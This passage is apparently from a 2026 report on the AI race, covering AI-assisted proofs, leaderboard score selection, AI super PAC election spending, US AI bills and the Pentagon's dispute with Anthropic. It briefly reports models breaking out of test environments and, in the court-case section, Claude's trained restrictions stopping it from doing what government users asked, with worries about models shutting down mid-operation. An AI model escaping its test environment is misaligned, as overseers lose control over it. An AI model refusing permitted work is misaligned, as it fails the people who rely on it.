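*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Several independent checking programs confirmed the 17-million-line proof within a day. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a version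 for people to read, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a colleague announced it hours after Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft. If it is correct, he may have had the first proof but still lose most of the credit.

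### What the labs gain

There is some evidence that results attract researchers, but not much. In 2025 OpenAI set up a science programme and said it wanted to hire "world-class" academics, according to TechBriefly (2025). Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, was one of the first to join. The Decoder reports that he had thought AI was far from matching human researchers until he worked with GPT-5 Pro, and that AI's recent progress influenced his decision. A lab with impressive results may therefore be able to recruit some people without offering as much money as Meta did.

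Results also bring useful praise. OpenAI presents an offer of free access for academics below a tribute from the mathematician Noga Alon to its solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The offer covers 100,000 researchers, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and some may later become customers or employees.

Investors seem less impressed by mathematical results. OpenAI proved Navier–Stokes in September and released hundreds of results in early October, yet by the end of that month it had lowered the valuation it was seeking. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on Anthropic's second day on the stock market, too late to raise the offer price, and the shares closed that day well below where they had started trading. Nvidia's shares also fell sharply that day, so the proof may have helped Anthropic's share price slightly without a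 visible effect.

The labs' largest claim is that a model able to do new mathematics can reason well about anything. Progress was surprisingly fast. Williams notes that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, replies that OpenAI has revealed too little about its methods for anyone to know whether the system is a step towards AGI. It might instead depend on Lean and on artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. Marcus is right that we cannot tell which from the proofs alone. Tests in fields where computers cannot check the answers would be better evidence of general reasoning.

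### Problems a computer can check

A lab that trains a model by trial and error has to tell good answers from bad ones. Lean checks proofs automatically, much as running a program tests code, so the model can learn from a huge number of attempts without a person marking them. Labs would therefore favour mathematics and programming even if they got no credit for it.

Prestige has a clearer effect on which problems AI labs choose. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that settling Navier–Stokes would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience how well their simulations work. The $1 million prize would not have covered the cost of the 10,000 agents OpenAI used, so the problem's fame and the chance to test the model better explain the choice.

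The contest may change the direction of AI if mathematical skills help with some kinds of research more than others. Williams suggests that proving theorems resembles the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, in which case the contest could also speed up the race. Much alignment research is harder to check, so a lab that wants quick and undeniable success has good reason to work on something else. No program can confirm that a model has the aims its developers intended in the way that Lean confirms a proof, and there is no famous list of alignment problems with prizes attached.

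### Mathematicians' objections

Tao's main objection is that a proof matters less than what people learn while looking for it. He warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Once someone has solved a problem, the priority rule gives others little reason to spend years looking for a clearer proof. The Riemann proof will test this fear. Tao expects it to take time to understand, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author.

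Others object to the work the labs leave for everyone else. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, describes more than three dozen mathematicians reacting to the October release with words such as "overwhelming". Mathematicians will have to work out which of some 700 manuscripts matter. Even for the proofs in Lean, somebody must confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians care about. By 10 October nobody had done this for OpenAI's set.

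OpenAI also faced complaints about its conduct before Navier–Stokes. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that in August some experts accused the company of research misconduct over ten earlier results. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still criticised the company's lack of transparency.

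OpenAI replies that people need to know how fast AI is advancing, and that the Navier–Stokes result is part of the warning. It also consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the October release. Anthropic handled an earlier result with more care. It reports that in August, when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found something new about the zeta function, two of the company's mathematicians examined how the finding related to previous work. But by November, Alpöge was releasing 17 million lines without a paper. These replies address the complaint about manners better than the one about secrecy, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

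In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics will go the way of chess and Go, which people still play although machines are better at them. The comparison is less comforting for careers, because chess players compete against each other, while a mathematician who wants credit for a new theorem now has to prove it before a machine does.

### Choosing which results to show

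Prestige can also distort the tests used to compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined LMArena, the ranking on which Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4. Visitors to the site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that a few large labs could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

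Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the reported score even if the versions are equally good. If luck varies each score with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points above their true level on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies received different scores, and other models ranked between them.

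The large labs also received more of the voting data, which they could use to train models that voters would like. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. LMArena disputed some of the figures and said its policy on private testing was public and open to every lab.

Some testers have since made cheating harder. Artificial Analysis, for example, moved mostly to private tests. Unsolved problems are a stronger safeguard, because no model can have memorised an answer that nobody knows.

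Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a lab can still choose which successes to announce, and only the lab knows how many attempts failed. OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that it had given the model, a success rate of 9% even counting partial solutions. An earlier announcement had put the rate at 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The October problems may have been harder, or OpenAI may have chosen the earlier ones more favourably.

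## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Laws can limit what a lab may release and make it publish what it knows about the dangers, so people who profit from AI care who writes the laws. In the congressional elections of November 2026, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes the spending figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $79 million equals about 14 hours of OpenAI's compute budget for the year, so even a small chance of a more favourable law could justify the expense.

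### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe their safety tests when they release a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

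The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. The final law resembles California's, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a third law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

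California's and New York's laws do not limit how fast a lab may work. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The industry objects more to what could follow. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China, so the country needs a single national framework. That would require pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. Opponents reply that Congress has no rules of its own to replace the state laws.

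### Five attempts at pre-emption

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican leaders try to add similar language to the yearly defence bill | Congress passes the defence bill without it |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | The laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down |
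| June 2026 | A draft bill combines federal duties with three years of pre-emption | Its sponsors follow it with a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | A revised version leaves stronger state laws alone |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covered Republicans' second attempt while they were still looking for votes. When it failed, Trump turned to an executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

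The later proposals offered more in return for pre-empting state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the 2025 ban would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight. LawAI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

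The White House could also stop a state law without spending on elections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Voters may have had other reasons, but his support for AI rules evidently did not stop him from winning.

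### The two networks

Leading the Future and Public First each run one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Started | August 2025 | A few months later |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards, and no pre-emption without a strong federal standard |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to a linked non-profit |
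| Money raised, by its own count | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

Andreessen and Horowitz run an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so their donations don't prove that OpenAI itself chose to back this campaign. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is another backer.

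Both totals are hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports Leading the Future's figure of $140 million, but two months later KERA News (2026) cited a total of just over $75 million from federal filings. The larger figure may include promises, or money held by affiliates that do not report to the election regulator. The sources of Public First's $80 million are largely unknown because the non-profit at its centre, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors. Brad Carson, who helps run it, said employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given money, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman.

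Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the company's first donation as election money. Anthropic (2026) says that its two $20 million donations pay for public education and policy work, and that neither can be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the education, Public First can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

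The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to the reposted article, both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, and they disagree most about pre-emption. Public First also wants to limit exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic supports regulation but does not oppose racing with other countries, since it said in February that good policy should keep America "ahead in the AI race".

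Outside the two networks, a newer group called Innovation Council Action pledged $100 million to support the industry's side, and the *New York Times* reported in February that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections. Ordinary lobbying costs much less. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying the federal government, while Meta spent about $26 million.

### Alex Bores's defeat

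Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, was one of the RAISE Act's two main authors. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress that the party was certain to keep. Leading the Future made him its first target.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

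On Stan's figures, Bores's allies outspent his opponents in the AI fight by almost two to one. If advertising reliably won votes, he should have gained on balance. Lasher also had strong advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the congressman retiring from the seat, and Nadler backed him. Leading the Future's advertisements could still have decided a close race, since attacks may work better than praise, but nobody can show this from the result.

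The attack advertisements were mostly about subjects other than AI rules. One criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, Lonsdale's company, because it sells software to the immigration authorities. The network's supportive advertisements also avoided AI rules. One called Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (Texas Tribune, 2026). Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 to show it, and Gober won his primary. The donors would presumably have advertised their view of regulation if they had believed that voters shared it.

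Leading the Future did not gain an ally in New York either, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The spending makes more sense as a warning. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White, who thought that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs were mostly addressing other candidates. But the warning was confusing, because writing an AI bill had brought Bores $15 million of support and national fame as well as $8 million of attacks. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

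### The general election

Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had expected the biggest spending to come in the autumn. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

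Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and fear for their jobs. A candidate who expects voters to dislike AI companies might well not want their help. Another explanation is that small sums for candidates who are certain to win can earn the goodwill of future lawmakers.

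Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other close contest. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, nearly half of the roughly $10 million that the network spent on the general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in *Fortune*'s count of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those on Public First's side. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a national swing against the president's party is a simpler explanation for such losses than opinions about AI.

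*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why the industry's long list of winning candidates is misleading. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes. White found the same pattern among the AI groups, which won every race in which their candidate was the clear favourite. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

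The filings do not show everything. Sledge reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and the network did not answer The Intercept's questions about it.

### What such spending can buy

Political scientists have tested campaign advertising many times and mostly found small effects on votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaigning in American general elections is zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people. On average the advertisements changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

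Advertising has more effect when voters have less other information about the candidates. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. This research supports the networks' decision to concentrate on primaries and suggests that $4.8 million was unlikely to rescue a Senate candidate in a bad year for her party.

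Evidence that money changes how legislators vote is also weak. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions. In three quarters of the cases, contributions had no clear effect on votes in Congress or had the opposite of the expected effect. Contributions have a clearer effect on who gets a meeting. In a later experiment by Kalla and Broockman with 191 congressional offices, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting if they knew the visitors were donors.

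These studies cover gifts to politicians, but Leading the Future relied more on the threat of attack. Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to write. It may have helped the crypto industry, whose political group Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost in 2024. The next year 18 Democratic senators voted for a law that the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have persuaded some of them, but others probably thought that any rules for digital currencies were better than none. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won, which should make the next threat less frightening.

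### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
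| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Binding standards, and liability when a model harms outsiders |

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the lack of pre-emption a remarkable shift. Even Trahan's bill had included pre-emption five months earlier. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version would have fined a lab up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, but would also have stopped any other federal body from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

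The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the race. It would let the government limit how fast a lab's models gain capability and require human oversight of the research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the whole takeoff period lasts in Gan's main case, where three labs are racing.

Anthropic had circulated its own, weaker draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 defines as catastrophic. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it had openly supported these policies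 since June.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The draft does not strictly contradict the position Anthropic backed in February, when it announced its first donation to Public First Action, because that group opposed pre-emption only without adequate federal safeguards. But it suggests that the safeguards Anthropic considers adequate are close to those that suit a large AI company, and it puts the two camps closer together than the $21 million of New York advertising implied.

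### Delay and backlash

Leading the Future's donors failed if they mainly wanted pre-emption, but had so far succeeded if they wanted to avoid binding federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, as the labs signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

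The super PACs were only partly responsible for that delay. Congress had passed no frontier AI law before they existed, it passes few important laws in an election year, and the president had called warnings about AI a hoax. The weakening of New York's RAISE Act is a better example of the industry getting what it wanted, but that came from negotiations in Albany in 2025, before Leading the Future had spent much on any race.

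AI companies certainly faced a backlash, although the election spending probably caused little of it. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the New York primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited anger at the attacks on candidates like Bores, but fundraisers have reason to tell donors that a movement is growing. November's local ballot measures are stronger evidence of a backlash because voters were deciding directly on data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 measures, though many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and land.

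In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Almost anyone can agree to "guardrails", including people who would prefer Leading the Future's national rulebook to California's law. The poll does not show that AI decides many votes, and Axios concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

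The labs' own accidents probably did more to change Congress than either network. When Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, she complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She described the bill as a floor for state laws, not a ceiling. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, represents Utah, where the White House had stopped Fiefia's bill. She said the SAFE AI Act would leave room for the state to set its own safeguards.

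The spending has had little effect on the race to general AI so far. The state laws that survived require labs to disclose more but don't slow them down, and the labs would have trained the same models in 2026 whoever won the New York primary. The largest effect of the spending could be to delay regulation. If fear of attack advertisements delays a law like the SAFE AI Act by even one year, labs will develop another generation of models without it, which would be a large benefit to the industry for $79 million. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, and Hashim and colleagues' publication, Transformer, expects AI spending on the 2028 elections to be far larger.

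## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can pressure a lab directly, as both a customer and a regulator. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI around the same time. The full $200 million equals about a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the contract would have done little harm. But during the dispute, the government also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

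### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude or change a model after delivery.

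In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, an objection that better models might remove. He objected to surveillance because existing law did not anticipate AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

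The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Unlike a president, Amodei cannot be voted out, and a company that builds fighter jets does not choose their missions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in court papers that in December 2025 its leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions. If so, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which gives the view of a think tank close to the administration, stresses the uncertainty this creates for commanders.

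This is a good argument for the Pentagon to switch AI suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for stopping others from buying Claude.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Hegseth was thus threatening to label Claude a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

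Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

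Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have destroyed Anthropic as a frontier lab, because Amazon and Google, which rent it much of its compute, also work for the military. The Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

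On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day. Someone who feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to want a contract with it, so the designation looks at least partly like a way to get better terms.

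### What other labs agreed to

By May, Anthropic was the only major model-maker that had refused the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). xAI had accepted it shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI signed a contract on the evening of the ban, as the commentary *AI 158 The Department of War* records.

OpenAI let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said its contract kept limits much like Anthropic's. The models would not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, and they would run on OpenAI's own cloud with its safeguards. After criticism from users and staff, Sam Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In April The Information reported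 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract also discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it gave the company no veto.

The Pentagon was evidently willing to mention these concerns in a contract if it kept the final decision. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a motive to criticize OpenAI, having just lost a customer to it, but a limit based on Pentagon policy does weaken if the Pentagon loosens the policy. Anthropic's limits did not depend on Pentagon policy, though the company would have struggled to find out whether anyone had broken them.

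Anthropic's rivals had begun loosening their rules before the dispute. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military use, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hegseth's clause made such loosening a condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The government had publicly used such powers only once before, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

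| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In his memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that officials should have given it a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose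 workings people cannot fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

Lin struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Gellis and Masnick note in *supply chain risk* that she also issued a permanent injunction forbidding the government to enforce the measures.

The appeals judges in Washington considered only the other designation, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use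 of Claude in a military operation abroad. A Reuters story in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Lin's account of the evidence makes these incidents look less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The majority's broader concern is still reasonable, because a model trained to refuse some requests may refuse others unexpectedly, but it applies to every lab's models.

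The majority rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he demanded that term and did not ask Anthropic to stay silent. The social media posts and Michael's memo support Lin's view that officials also wanted to punish criticism. Officials probably had both motives. Lin also had to judge much broader measures, including a government-wide ban, which are harder to explain as an ordinary choice of supplier.

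Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. At the hearing in May, Law & Crime reports, Henderson connected these words with a bad actor and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness". If "manipulate" includes limits a supplier openly announces, the law could apply to any lab that trains its models to refuse requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

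On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided by mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the president's administration in three major cases since 2018. Until the judges decide, civilian agencies may buy Claude but the Pentagon's exclusion stands.

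### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, including at least half of what it earned from defence contractors and similar customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

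Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, but nobody outside the company can check this. Its revenue and valuation still grew enormously during 2026. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, less than a month after Trump announced the ban, so this growth does not show that the full ban would have been harmless. The Pentagon's other designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic can manage without the military's direct business. Nobody knows whether it could have survived if Amazon and Google had been forbidden to deal with it.

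The refusal probably improved Anthropic's reputation with the public. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, though Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising a few weeks earlier may explain part of the rise. Most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, so the downloads cannot account for much of its growth.

The evidence on hiring is anecdotal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also supported Anthropic in court. Their support suggests that the refusal made Anthropic more attractive to the researchers that labs compete for, but it does not show that more researchers joined the company.

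### What the dispute teaches other labs

The lesson so far for labs that want military contracts is that the Pentagon punishes restraint. It excluded the one company that refused its terms and signed contracts with that company's rivals. If the September ruling stands, officials can treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk without showing that the supplier meant any harm. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

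The threat may also discourage labs from criticising the government. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out that an administration generally opposed to regulating AI has repeatedly singled out one AI company. Other labs could conclude that light regulation depends on staying on good terms with officials.

Elsewhere, restraint hurt Anthropic less than it had feared and may have brought it some customers and goodwill. But Anthropic had unusual advantages. Government work was a small part of its business, it could afford a long court case, and it had a model that officials badly wanted. In April, weeks after the ban, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A smaller lab with an ordinary model would have had much less bargaining power.

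Anthropic's refusal, like the later restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, limited how its models were used without slowing its research. The refusal came in the same month that the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The dispute also gives a cautious lab another reason to race, because a government is less likely to cut off a company whose models it cannot easily replace.

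## Selling AI chips to China

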